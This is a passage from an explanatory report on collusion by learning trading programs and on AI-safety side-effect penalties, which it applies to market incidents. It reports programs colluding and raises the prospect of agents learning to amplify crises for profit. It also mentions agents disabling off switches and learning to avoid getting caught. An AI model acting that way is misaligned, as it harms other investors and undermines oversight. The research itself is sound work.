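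This kind of collusion works only if prices reveal how the speculators traded. Heavy noise trading hides their orders. A low ξ does too, because the market maker then studies orders closely to learn the asset's value. Even competing speculators must then trade cautiously to keep their information valuable, so noise trades make up more of the total order flow. Dou and colleagues proved that, in either case, even perfectly rational speculators could not sustain collusion through price-triggered punishments.

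### A shared bias against aggressive trades

The programs earned supracompetitive profits in those markets too, but this time because both had wrongly learned that large orders were bad. When Dou and colleagues forced one program to trade more aggressively for a period, the other did not react, so neither was deterring the other.

Adding noise to the two-trader example shows how this can happen. Suppose noise traders toss a coin each period and either buy or sell 6 units, and the rival buys 4 units. The other trader's results are then:

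| Order | Noise traders sell | Noise traders buy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 units | $40 profit | $8 loss | $16 profit |
| 3 units | $33 profit | $3 loss | $15 profit |

The larger order is better on average, but its results vary more. After a few unlucky tosses, a Q-learning program may estimate that 4 units is worse than 3. It then stops buying 4, except in rare experiments, so it has little chance to correct the estimate. If good luck makes it overrate an order, it keeps using that order and soon corrects the error. Large orders are therefore more likely to drop out of use than small ones, and both traders become more cautious. Dou and colleagues call this route "artificial stupidity" and the first "artificial intelligence".

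The strength of the bias depends on the learning rate, α. Dou and colleagues used the same profit measure as Calvano and colleagues, which runs from 0 for competition to 1 for a perfect cartel. In the noisy market, the measure was about 0.8 when both speculators had an α of 0.1 and about 0.2 when both had an α of 0.001. When one speculator had an α of 0.1 and the other 0.001, the slower and more accurate learner scored about 1.2 and its rival about 0.1.

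Each firm therefore has a reason to improve its program, but if both do, most of the extra profit disappears. Dou and colleagues let the programs choose their own α and found that they could settle on high values, in effect colluding to stay crude. Real trading firms probably wouldn't do the same for long, since their developers can see that a better program would make more money.

Under Lindner and colleagues' test, the goal as specified causes the harm in the quiet market, while malfunction causes the harm in the noisy market. The reasons are the same as in the pricing experiments.

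### How much others lose

In the quiet market with ξ at 500, the profit measure was about 0.75, and each speculator earned about 10% more than it would have by competing. The percentage is small because even a perfect cartel of two speculators earns only 12.5% more than two competitors in this kind of market.

In the two-trader example, a profit measure of 0.75 corresponds to each trader buying 3.5 units. Each then earns $17.50, the sellers lose $35, and the price rises by $7. The pricing error is $5, compared with $4 when each trader buys 4 units, so a 9% increase in profit comes with a 25% increase in mispricing. Dou and colleagues measure how informative prices are by comparing the variance of the speculators' orders with that of the noise traders' orders. By that measure, cutting orders from 4 units to 3.5 makes prices about 23% less informative. These figures come from the example, but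 the simulations also produced less informative prices, more mispricing and lower liquidity.

The speculators' profits came from different people in different markets:

| ξ | Typical size of noise trades | How speculators colluded | Average profit of each | Who lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.1 | Punishment | 54 | Information-insensitive investors (108) |
| 500 | 100 | Learning bias | 54 | Information-insensitive investors (88) and noise traders (20) |
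| 500 | 250 | Learning bias | 54.5 | Noise traders (125) |
| 5 | 2 | Learning bias | 0.54 | Mostly noise traders (0.8) |

With the largest noise trades, the information-insensitive investors gained about 16. The market maker roughly broke even in every case. Some of the losses in the table would have occurred without collusion, because informed speculators also profit when they compete. In the first market, each speculator would have earned about 49 without colluding.

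Dou and colleagues interpret the assets in their study as options and futures that are about to expire. On that reading, the information-insensitive investors include small investors who trade on price patterns, and pension funds and insurers that buy the contracts as a hedge. None of them could easily notice that the speculators were trading less aggressively than they could.

Some remedies would work against only one of the two routes to collusion, punishment and learning bias. Programs that gave less weight to future profit colluded less through punishment, but their learning bias hardly changed. Raising the number of speculators from two towards nine made prices more informative in both kinds of market. It also lowered the profit measure in the quiet market once there were at least four speculators, but raised it in the noisy market, contrary to the theoretical model's prediction.

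### Market makers that do not undercut each other

Dou and colleagues assumed a market maker that did not exploit any market power. Jean-Edouard Colliard, Thierry Foucault and Stefano Lovo studied a market in which a few market makers with market power used Q-learning themselves. Yang reports in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, a commentary with the same title as the paper it discusses, that the programs in their study did not undercut each other's prices.

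Their market follows a standard model in which some customers know more than the market makers. Suppose an asset is equally likely to be worth $110 or $90. One customer in five knows its value, and the others buy or sell at random. A customer is then more likely to buy when the asset is worth $110, so an asset that a customer wants to buy is worth $102 on average. Competing market makers would charge about $102. If two of them charge $105 and share the customers, each earns an average of $1.50 for every customer who buys. If one of them cut its price to $104, it would attract all the customers and earn an average of $2 for each one who buys.

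Yang connects the failure to undercut with the bias that Dou and colleagues found. A market maker that undercuts earns more on average, but its results vary more because it trades with every well-informed customer instead of half of them. A program that abandons an action after a few bad results may never learn that undercutting is more profitable.

Wider spreads affect other people more directly than the speculators' behavior does, because anyone who wants to trade immediately pays them, whether or not they know anything about the asset. The two problems could also occur together. Dou and colleagues report that their speculators still learned to trade less aggressively when the market maker also used Q-learning.

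Learning to trade cautiously can also be useful. In another simulation Yang describes, speculators using Q-learning were less likely to attack a currency and so avoided setting off a crisis.

### Is holding back collusion?

Aaron Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion". He takes it to mean a secret agreement and to suggest wrongdoing, but Dou and colleagues say their programs had no agreement, communication or intent.

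Brown is right about ordinary usage, but Dou and colleagues define collusion by behaviour. In their sense, traders collude if together they earn more than they would by competing, and if each could gain in the short term by deviating at the others' expense. Both routes meet this definition, but calling the second one collusion is a loose use of the word, since two programs that independently underrate large orders are only making the same mistake.

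The title of Brown's article also makes the broader claim that this is just how markets work. That is partly true, because informed traders always hold back to some extent. In the two-trader example, even competitors stop buying when the price is still $4 too low. But ordinary self-interest does not explain why they would stop at 3 or 3.5 units each, because either one could earn more that period by buying more. Either fear of what would happen in the next period or a mistaken estimate must also be restraining them.

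Whether this behavior is called collusion matters for deciding if anyone has broken the law, but it does not change the sellers' losses or the pricing error. Winston Dou told Fortune (2025) that financial regulators aim to keep markets competitive and efficient as well as stable. Trading too little is unlikely to trigger the usual controls on trading algorithms.

### From simple learners to real trading firms

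Yang raises a more practical objection, questioning whether a firm would train a program for so long before using it. Market conditions might change too much in the meantime, and there might never be enough data. The length of the simulations supports this doubt. Each simulated period ends when the asset's value becomes known. If one suitable contract expired every trading day, even the shortest simulations, at 20 million periods, would correspond to nearly 80,000 years of trading.

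A firm would therefore have to train such a program in a simulated market, against simulated rivals. This might not be enough, because the pricing programs that Calvano and colleagues trained lost most of their extra profit, at least for a while, when they met new rivals.

Yang also asks whether programs whose behaviour matches economic theory have actually learned the principles of collusion. The answer makes little difference to the people who trade with them, but it matters for predicting what the programs will do when the market changes. A program that has only memorised responses may behave oddly in a situation it has rarely encountered.

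Real trading programs are probably more sophisticated than these, which could make collusion either more or less likely. More accurate learning weakens the bias against large orders. But when Dou and colleagues gave their programs more information, such as past orders or a longer price history, collusion through punishment became stronger. Better programs might therefore stop colluding through learning errors but become better at colluding through punishment. Collusion doesn't require identical programs, since profits stayed high in most experiments that paired programs with different learning rates.

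Few firms seem to have been using such programs when Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, reviewed the evidence in *Monsters in the deep* (2024). He cited a survey by the Dutch regulator AFM of firms that trade with their own money. Machine learning was common among these firms, but mostly in the form of simple statistical models. Most of them thought reinforcement learning might be promising in future. Hall believed that firms used more complex models to look for trading signals, which they then built into conventional, more predictable programs. Dou and colleagues describe their simulations as a proof of concept.

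### Planning ahead and exploiting trend-followers

Speculators that hold back move prices too little, but those that plan several steps ahead might profit by moving prices too far. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (October 2026) reported research by Itay Goldstein and Dou on how informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate "positive-feedback" investors, who buy because a price has risen and sell because it has fallen.

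A simple example, separate from that research, shows why such investors are vulnerable. Suppose an asset is worth $100 and trades at that price, and each unit bought or sold moves the price by $1. This time, traders pay the price as it moves:

1. The speculators buy 4 units between them, at an average of $102, and the price rises to $104.
2. Trend-followers see the rise and buy another 4 units, at an average of $106. The price reaches $108.
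3. The speculators sell their 4 units, also at an average of $106, and the price falls back to $104.

The speculators have made $16. The trend-followers paid $6 too much for each of the 4 units they hold, so they will lose $24 once the price returns to $100. The remaining $8 goes to the other traders.

A program that considered only its immediate profit would not start this scheme, because it has to anticipate the second step to see why it should pay an average of $102 for something worth $100. The speculators also have to coordinate, since each would do better by selling just before the other, while the price is still near $108. If both sell early, they may push the price down before the trend-followers have bought. Restraint, which makes prices adjust too slowly in the earlier experiments, would help create a bubble here.

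### Agents that profit from instability

In the 2024 speech, Hall used two imaginary programs to make a more general argument about profit-seeking trading agents. The first, "Val", estimates what assets are worth and trades towards that value. Hall's main worry about programs like Val was that they would become too similar and sell together in a crisis. The second, "Flo", predicts what other traders will do and profits from those predictions.

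In discussing Flo, Hall argues that a program rewarded only for profit will learn whatever behaviour earns the most in its surroundings, which include other traders. Sudden imbalances between buyers and sellers can be very profitable for a program that predicts them well, and a program that benefits from these imbalances has a reason to make them larger or more likely. At the extreme, it might learn that market instability offers the best profits and amplify any shock. People might not notice this incentive on ordinary days.

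Such a program could profit from forced selling. In the earlier example, each 1% fall in the price led to further falls that brought the total to 2%. Suppose a program sells an asset short and pushes its price from $100 to $99, receiving an average of $99.50. Forced sales then take the price to $98. The program buys the same quantity back at an average of $98.50 and earns about 1%, without using any information about the asset's value. Much of the loss falls on the people whose collateral it helped to wipe out.

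This may not be easy, because other traders might notice that the asset had become cheap and buy it before the forced sales began. Hall acknowledged that human traders already have the same incentive, and UK rules on market abuse are meant to restrain them. But a program might learn the strategy without anyone at the firm intending or recognising it.

Hall presented the speech as a thought experiment about future systems, not a description of current markets. The experiments by Dou and colleagues, which Hall cited, support the concern about collusion but do not show programs amplifying shocks. They directly show programs trading too little, which reduces liquidity and could make a shock from elsewhere move prices further.

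In April 2025, the Financial Policy Committee also warned that models might learn that stress events raise their profits and act "to increase the likelihood of such events", according to News Sniffer's *Bank of England says AI software could create market crisis for profit*. That October, Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank of England saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time, according to Les Commons's *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. By April 2026, the Bank expected the risks to increase, "potentially rapidly", as firms planned to use more advanced AI.

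Hall returned to the subject in November 2026, this time warning that autonomous AI trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, according to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026).

In 2024, Hall suggested several safeguards beyond the usual loss limits and kill switches. Firms could train an agent to follow the regulator's rule book, as the AI company Anthropic trains language models to follow a written "constitution". They would then have to check that the agent valued following the rules and had not merely learned to avoid getting caught. Hall also proposed stress tests that search for a hidden incentive to amplify shocks, and tests in simulated markets with other agents. Unlike past prices, a simulated market can react to a program's orders.

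## How side-effect measures for single agents work

Hall suggested training trading agents to follow a regulator's rule book, which lists things an agent must not do. AI safety researchers have tried to do without such a list, since no list could be complete. They use a side-effect measure, a formula that scores how much the agent has changed its surroundings, and subtract the score from the agent's reward.

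### A penalty for change

Most proposals fit a form set out by Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*:

total reward = task reward − β × deviation of the actual state from the baseline state

A side-effect measure compares the actual state of the world with a baseline state. The deviation measure turns the difference into a number, and the scale factor β sets that number's weight relative to the task reward.

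Suppose a household robot earns 10 points for carrying a cup to the kitchen and loses a point for every second it takes. A vase stands in the shortest path, and going around it takes two seconds longer. If breaking the vase counts as a deviation of 1 and β is 5, the robot goes around, because breaking the vase would save it two points but lose it five. If β is 1, the robot takes the shortest path and breaks the vase, because the penalty is only one point.

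The same penalty can still allow damage that a task requires. Making an omelette means breaking eggs, which also can't be undone. If the omelette earns 10 points and breaking the eggs counts as a deviation of 1, the robot makes the omelette when β is 5 but not when β is 20. Krakovna and colleagues prefer a penalty to a ban on irreversible changes because a ban would rule out the omelette however much anyone wanted it.

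### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the starting state, the house as it was when someone switched the robot on. This works if only the robot changes anything. But if a person eats a slice of cake, the house no longer matches the baseline, so the robot has a reason to take the cake away before anyone can eat it. Krakovna and colleagues call this behavior interference.

A second baseline, inaction from the start, is the house as it would be now if the robot had never done anything. The person eats the cake in that imaginary house too, so the robot has no reason to interfere. However, the robot may now have a reason to undo its own work, a behaviour called offsetting. Suppose a vase is rolling towards the edge of a table, and the robot earns 10 points for catching it. The vase breaks in the imaginary house, so the robot is penalised, say, one point for every second the real vase stays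 whole. With 20 seconds left, the robot would score −10 if it caught the vase and kept it safe, but 9 if it caught the vase, collected the reward and dropped the vase a second later.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposed a third baseline, stepwise inaction, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The robot receives one penalty for catching the vase. After that, doing nothing would leave the vase whole, so the robot gains nothing by dropping it.

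This baseline can miss delayed effects. If the robot drops a vase from a high window, the vase is still whole a moment later, and by the time it lands, it would break even if the robot did nothing. Researchers therefore simulate what happens if the robot drops the vase and then stays idle, and what happens if it stays idle from the start, and compare the two outcomes.

Looking ahead still doesn't give the agent a reason to prevent damage it has set in motion. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that opens the front door to go to the shop. The wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. The agent receives the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door. One step later, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so the baseline now includes the broken vase. Closing the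 door wouldn't cancel the earlier penalty, so the agent leaves it open. If the baseline were inaction from the start, the agent would have a reason to close the door, because in that baseline the door never opened.

A good baseline would therefore make the robot close the door but not drop the vase it has just caught. Lindner and colleagues explain that opening the door was only a step towards the task, while keeping the vase whole was the point of the task. They found no existing baseline that separates the two cases. One proposed fix is to keep comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the robot had never acted, and to reward the robot for as long as its task stays done. Lindner and colleagues object that this would give the robot a reason to avoid being switched off. As a compromise, Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, suggest starting the comparison only a short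 time back, so that the robot would tidy up after itself but would not reverse old changes that people had come to rely on.

### Three ways to measure deviation

One obvious measure is whether the robot can still return to the baseline state. Breaking one vase makes that impossible, so the deviation is already at its maximum, and the measure gives the robot no reason to avoid breaking a hundred more.

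Relative reachability, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues introduced in 2018, avoids this by looking at every possible state of the world:

deviation = (1 ÷ number of states) × Σₛ max(R(b; s) − R(c; s), 0)

Here b is the baseline state, c is the current state, and R(x; s) is how easily the agent can get from state x to state s. In the simplest version, R is 1 if the agent can get there and 0 if it can't. In the discounted version, R shrinks with each step the agent needs. The deviation is the average loss of reachability over all states, and gains don't offset losses.

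Attainable utility preservation, from Turner and colleagues, uses goals instead of states. The designer chooses a set of extra reward functions, which can be random. For each of these, Qᵢ(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent could earn if it took action a in state s and then pursued goal i as well as possible. With ∅ standing for doing nothing,

deviation = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| ÷ Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

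A small example shows how the two measures work. A robot starts in the top-left square of a two-by-two hall, a vase is in the top right, and the robot has to get to the bottom right. It moves one square at a time, never diagonally, and breaks the vase if it enters the vase's square. Both routes take two steps.

The robot can be in any of three squares while the vase is whole and any of four once the vase is broken. That makes seven possible states, and the robot can reach all of them from the start. If it steps into the vase, it can reach only the four states with a broken vase, so the simple version of relative reachability gives a deviation of 3 ÷ 7, or about 0.43. If it steps down instead, it can still reach all seven, and the deviation is zero.

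The attainable utility example uses two extra goals. Goal A is to stand in the bottom left with the vase whole, and goal B is to stand in the bottom right whatever has happened to the vase. For simplicity, a goal is worth 1 once the robot has reached it, 0.9 if the robot is one step away, 0.81 if it is two steps away, and 0 if the goal is impossible.

| First move | Value of goal A | Value of goal B | Relative reachability | Attainable utility |
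|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| Down, around the vase | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Right, into the vase | 0 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

The 0.58 is the sum of the two changes, 0.90 and 0.09, divided by 1.71. Both measures penalize breaking the vase most. Attainable utility also gives the harmless step a small penalty, because moving changes the distance to each goal. Discounted relative reachability would do the same.

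Attainable utility counts increases as well as decreases in what a robot can achieve, so that the robot is penalized for disabling its off switch. A robot that is about to be switched off will soon be unable to achieve anything, so disabling the switch improves its prospects for almost every goal. A measure that counted only decreases would impose no penalty for this. However, Krakovna and colleagues point out that counting increases can also get in the way of changes that people want.

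The future-tasks approach, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2020, starts from the reason side effects matter: someone may later want the robot to do something else in the same house. It adds a bonus for being able to do those tasks, where each task is to reach a particular state:

bonus = β × D × Σᵢ F(i) × γ^(nᵢ)

F(i) is the probability that task i comes next, nᵢ is the number of steps it would take, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. D is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before then. In the four-square hall, a robot that breaks the vase loses the bonus for three of the seven possible tasks.

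This bonus alone would again give the robot a reason to interfere, because some future task might need the cake. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a second robot that has done nothing since the start, and count a task as finished only when both robots have finished it. The exponent becomes the larger of the two robots' step counts. If the person would have eaten the cake anyway, the second robot can never finish a task that needs it, so the first robot gains nothing by saving the cake. They proved that this version creates no reason to interfere in worlds without randomness. In such worlds, it produces the same incentives as relative reachability.

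### Tests in grid worlds

From 2018 to 2020, researchers tested these ideas mostly in grid worlds, small maps with a few dozen states in which the agent moves one square at a time. They used each world to check for a particular fault. Krakovna and colleagues used three main worlds in their 2018 work. In the first, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a diner, and the agent can take it away. In the second, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt. In the third, a box blocks the way to the goal, and an agent taking the shortest route pushes it into a corner from which nobody can retrieve it.

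The Q-learning agents trained for 10,000 episodes with each combination of baseline and deviation measure, and the results are averages over 20 runs. With the starting state as the baseline, agents using relative reachability or attainable utility took the sushi off the belt. With inaction from the start as the baseline, agents using discounted relative reachability rescued the vase, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt. Agents that only tried to keep the baseline state reachable pushed the box into the corner with every baseline. Agents using relative reachability or attainable utility passed all three tests with the stepwise baseline.

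For each design, however, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β and kept the one that did best on a hidden score that included side effects. A designer who already had such a score could train the agent on it. The results therefore show that a suitable β exists in these worlds, but not how to find one elsewhere. For the future-tasks approach, the researchers used a more practical rule and chose the highest β that still let the agent do its task.

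Turner and colleagues tested agents in five worlds, including one with an off switch and one with a person pacing back and forth. An agent gained 1 point for finishing the task and lost 2 for causing the side effect. Attainable utility preservation passed all five tests with 30 random extra goals and a perfect model for looking nine steps ahead. Relative reachability failed two, because the agent disabled the off switch in one and put the rescued vase back on the belt in the other. The researchers expected it to pass both if it used the stepwise baseline and counted increases, so those choices probably mattered more than whether the measure used states or goals. A version of attainable utility preservation without a model of the world also failed the off-switch test, because it looked only one step ahead.

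Five random goals were enough to avoid side effects in the box world, although none of them had anything to do with that aim. Turner and colleagues take this as a sign that very different goals depend on the same things. For example, a box stuck in a corner gets in the way of many plans.

The tests of the future-tasks approach added puzzles in which the agent collects coins and can get boxes stuck on the way. The numbers below are interferences (in the sushi world) or side effects (in the others) per episode:

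| Bonus | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two boxes, two coins | Three boxes, three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, without the second robot | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not feasible |
| Future tasks, with the second robot | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not feasible |
| Same, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

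The exact method ran out of memory on the largest puzzle, even though that puzzle is tiny by most standards. The neural network could handle it but let through about a third of the side effects.

### SafeLife

In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) built a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each square of a grid is alive or dead. A dead square with exactly three living neighbours comes to life, and a living square with fewer than two or more than three living neighbours dies. Disturbing one square can therefore destroy a whole pattern or start one that spreads. The agent earns points for building patterns in marked places or for removing red ones. Green patterns earn it no points, and damage to them counts as a side effect.

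The test levels are 26 by 26 squares, with 100 levels of each type. To score side effects, Wainwright and Eckersley compare where the green squares ended up with where they would have been if the agent had done nothing. Some levels contain "spawners", which create new living squares at random, so the comparison uses averages over 1,000 further time steps.

Wainwright and Eckersley also trained agents with a simple penalty for every square that differed from its starting state. The agents still caused many side effects, and when the penalty was large they tended to do nothing. In levels with spawners, the penalty gave them a reason to destroy the spawners before new patterns could appear, which is another example of interference.

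Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, brought attainable utility preservation to SafeLife, where a level can have billions of states. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress what it saw into a single number. That number, which had no particular meaning, became the only extra goal. A second network spent a million steps learning how well the agent could pursue it. The agent then trained on the real task, with a penalty for actions that changed its ability to pursue the extra goal. The table compares it with an agent that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty:

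| Task | Side effects compared with the unpenalised agent | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green squares | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns, more green squares | 63% | Lower |
| Remove patterns | about 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns, with spawners | 39% | 111% |

The last result is the most impressive, because the level keeps changing by itself and the simple starting-state penalty usually left the agent with no reward. In the second and third tasks, the simple penalty prevented more side effects than attainable utility preservation did, but its agents earned less reward. Turner and colleagues were surprised that their penalty sometimes raised the task reward, and suspect that it happened to guide the agent's learning.

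These agents faced the same eight levels in training and testing. In a separate experiment with a new level every episode, the penalty still reduced side effects, but agents that trained on more levels generally caused more side effects. Using four or eight extra goals made the results worse, although more goals had helped in the grid worlds, and Turner and colleagues could not explain why. Increasing the scale factor eventually made the agent stop moving.

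### Little follow-up, and a turn to language models

Researchers seem to have done little since 2020 to develop these penalties. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, published in November 2026, briefly describes the side-effects literature using only examples from 2017 to 2020. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses the stepwise baseline and penalizes the agent for reducing the value of imagined future situations.

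The clearest recent descendant comes from Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. They list three limits of attainable utility preservation: it requires the best achievable value for each extra goal, it offers no principled way to set the scale factor, and it guarantees nothing about how often harm occurs. They replace the extra goals with ratings from several "overseers", such as small language models. An action's deviation is the total difference between its ratings and those of a cautious baseline action. After each step, the scale factor λ changes by a simple rule:

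new λ = old λ + η × (harm − target)

If η is 0.1 and the target is 0.10, a violation with a harm of 1 raises λ by 0.09, and a harmless step lowers it by 0.01. λ therefore has no net change when one step in ten is such a violation. Overman and Bayati proved that the long-run rate of harm does not exceed the target, as long as the baseline action is always harmless and the method receives a measure of the harm each step did.

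In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played a text adventure 10 times for 100 steps, with five overseers running on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The rate of ethical violations was 21.5% without the penalty and 10.9% with the penalty and a target of 10%. The average reward fell from 54 to 49, a drop smaller than the typical variation between runs. The game has no "do nothing" option, so the baseline was whichever action had the fewest violations. A language model had to identify the violations beforehand, which is much of the work that a side-effect measure is supposed to save.

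Other recent work counts the side effects of language-model agents without a do-nothing baseline. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. It compared every change they made with a list of changes the user had authorised. An agent that cancels a whole series of meetings when asked to cancel one has caused a side effect, even if nobody minds. The models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs, and in 12.8% of those that achieved the user's goal. The rate was 38.8% for ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked first, and 8.4% for the rest. Someone has to write a list of authorised changes for every task, which is practical for a benchmark but difficult for an agent with open-ended work.

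Training agents to avoid such mistakes has had mixed results. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), adding examples of what not to do worked no better than training on the good examples alone.

### What the tests take for granted

The grid worlds and SafeLife share assumptions that suit a household robot much better than a trading program. The agent has a position in space, and it does damage by touching, pushing or disturbing things nearby. In SafeLife the damage can spread, but it starts in the squares next to the agent. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might have more distant effects that do not change its ability to pursue the extra goals.

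The penalty does not account for anyone else's welfare. The diner and the pacing person in the grid worlds are little more than moving objects, and the first version of SafeLife has no other agents. All three deviation measures depend on what the agent can reach or achieve. A robot that locks a neighbour out of the house but keeps the key can still reach every state it could reach before, so the simple version of relative reachability gives a deviation of zero. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) likewise notes that attainable utility and future tasks protect the agent's own options. Naiff and Goel explain that this focus on the agent also leaves a loophole, because a measure that penalises an agent for gaining power may not cover a second machine that the agent builds and does not control.

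The tests also assume that small actions usually have small effects. In a chaotic world, almost any action eventually changes a great deal, including the weather. Lindner and colleagues argue that an agent able to predict these changes would face a large penalty for anything it did, so it would do nothing. If the designer lowered the scale factor to get the agent to act, the penalty might no longer prevent serious damage.

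Finally, every test world has a harmless "do nothing" action, which many real tasks lack. If a robot is driving along a winding road, doing nothing means a crash, so the stepwise baseline does not penalize the robot for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. Lindner and colleagues conclude that the baseline should be a policy known to be safe, although designing one for a task that needs constant control is an unsolved problem. Krakovna and colleagues instead see the baseline as a description of what happens by default. In their view, a bad default outcome is not a side effect, because the agent did not cause it.

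## Would side-effect measures have registered these harms?

Researchers designed side-effect measures for agents in small simulated worlds, and nobody seems to have applied them to the flash crash, Knight Capital or the other market cases. This section uses the published definitions to estimate the score each case would have received. Where the real figures are unknown, it uses simple invented ones. The results are therefore arguments about the measures, not experimental findings.

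### Which harms count as side effects

The usual definition already excludes some of the cases, because Lindner and colleagues count only harms that a perfect optimiser would also cause.

| Case | Source of the harm |
|---|---|
| Sale of E-minis, 2010 | Goal as specified, made worse by other firms' programs |
| Safety pauses in individual shares, 2010 | Many systems together |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Malfunction |
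| Quantitative funds, 2007 | Many systems together |
| Cryptocurrency liquidations, 2025 | Goal as specified and many systems together |
| Citigroup, 2022 | Goal as specified, though a trader entered it by mistake |
| Collusion through learned punishment | Goal as specified, but only with at least two systems |
| Collusion through a shared learning bias | Malfunction in at least two systems |
| RealPage | Goal as specified, if the software aimed for its users' combined profit |
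| German petrol stations | Unclear, because researchers never saw the programs |

Knight's failure falls outside the definition, and so does collusion from a shared learning bias.

A side-effect measure could still give these harms a high score, because it compares states of the world regardless of why they differ. But the score helps only if it changes which action the program chooses, and Power Peg, the faulty function in Knight's router, did not compare actions. The learning programs did, so a penalty based on the score would have affected them, though not necessarily for the better.

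### When doing nothing does the damage

Krakovna and colleagues define doing nothing as having the same effect as turning the agent off for one step. This is a reasonable baseline for a program that sells shares, because other people lose nothing if it stops, but a poor one for a market maker. On 6 May 2010, many firms' programs paused after the fall in E-minis, and buyers disappeared from the order books of individual shares. Because pausing counts as doing nothing, each program's deviation from the baseline would have been zero at every step of the pause.

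The measure could also have penalised a firm for helping. Suppose one market maker had kept bidding $39 for Accenture while every other buyer disappeared. The price would have stayed near $39 instead of dropping to one cent. Compared with doing nothing, the firm would have changed the price by $38.99, which a penalty on price changes would have counted as a very large impact.

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) uses a different baseline, a world in which nobody switched the system on. Without that market maker, other firms might have taken its place years earlier, and some of them might have kept trading through the crash. Compared with that world, pausing could count as harm. But the answer depends on how the industry would have developed without that firm, which nobody can estimate with much confidence.

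A designer could instead use a baseline in which the program keeps offering to trade, so that pausing would count as a deviation. *Strengthening Our Equity Market Structure* (Schapiro, 2010) describes a precedent in the "specialists" who once handled trading on the main US exchanges. They had a duty to supply liquidity, keep prices from jumping, and avoid trades that would make a price move worse. However, a firm that kept buying through a genuine collapse could lose a lot of money. Schapiro also only asked whether modern firms should have similar duties.

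Krakovna and colleagues would say that a bad default outcome is not a side effect, because the agent did not cause it. This argument is less convincing for market makers than for a household robot. Investors leave stop-loss orders with their brokers partly because they expect someone to be there to buy, and market makers earn money by usually being there.

A similar difficulty arises with cryptocurrency exchanges. If their software did not liquidate accounts that were running out of collateral, the losses could fall on the exchange or on traders with winning positions. A side-effect measure that used inaction as its baseline would therefore compare one harm with another.

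### Prices that recovered and losses that did not

By about 3 p.m. on 6 May, most shares were trading at normal prices again, according to the regulators' summary in MarketWatch. The score from a measure based only on prices would have depended heavily on when it was taken. Shortly after 2:45, it would have reflected a fall of more than 5% in E-minis within a few minutes, but a quarter of an hour later it would have reflected a much smaller change.

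Armstrong and Levinstein propose tracking millions or even billions of varied facts about the world, so that a powerful agent could not do much without changing some of them. One of their examples is the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The equivalent figure for New York would not have shown most of the flash crash. The Dow fell almost 1,000 points at its worst but closed only 348 points down, and it was already down most of those 348 points when the large sale began.

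Some investors' losses were permanent, however. Schapiro reported that the crash triggered more than $2 billion of individual investors' stop-loss orders in half an hour. As a hypothetical, she said that if all of these orders had been executed at 10% below the closing price, the investors would have lost over $200 million. In a later interview with Marketplace (2011), she said that many investors had sold at unreasonably low prices in trades that the exchanges did not cancel. The interviewer had heard from some who also faced huge tax bills because of the sales.

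Whether relative reachability registers such a loss depends on what the state description includes. Suppose a share trades at $40, and an investor has left a stop-loss order with a broker. A program's selling pushes the price to $20, the broker sells the investor's shares at that price, and the price then returns to $40.

| What the description includes | Possible states | Reachable after the recovery | Deviation |
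|---|---|---|---|
| Price only | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Price, and whether the investor has sold | 3 | 2 | 0.33 |

In the second row, the three states are a price of $40 before the investor sells, $20 after the sale and $40 after the sale. The program can't undo the sale, so it can never return to the first state. Attainable utility can miss the loss in the same way. Once the price recovers, the program can pursue most goals as well as before, so the measure registers the loss only if some of the extra goals involve the investor's holdings.

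The description would also need to include the investor's money. If the investor buys the shares back at $40, they have the same number of shares as before, and the loss of $20 a share appears only in their bank balance. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in their measure, which counts how long an agent needs to return to a state but not what returning would cost.

Including everyone's holdings in the measure creates a different problem, because ordinary trades are often irreversible too. A buyer has no obligation to sell a share back at the same price. A measure that recorded every change of ownership would therefore penalize a program for ordinary trades as well as for forced sales.

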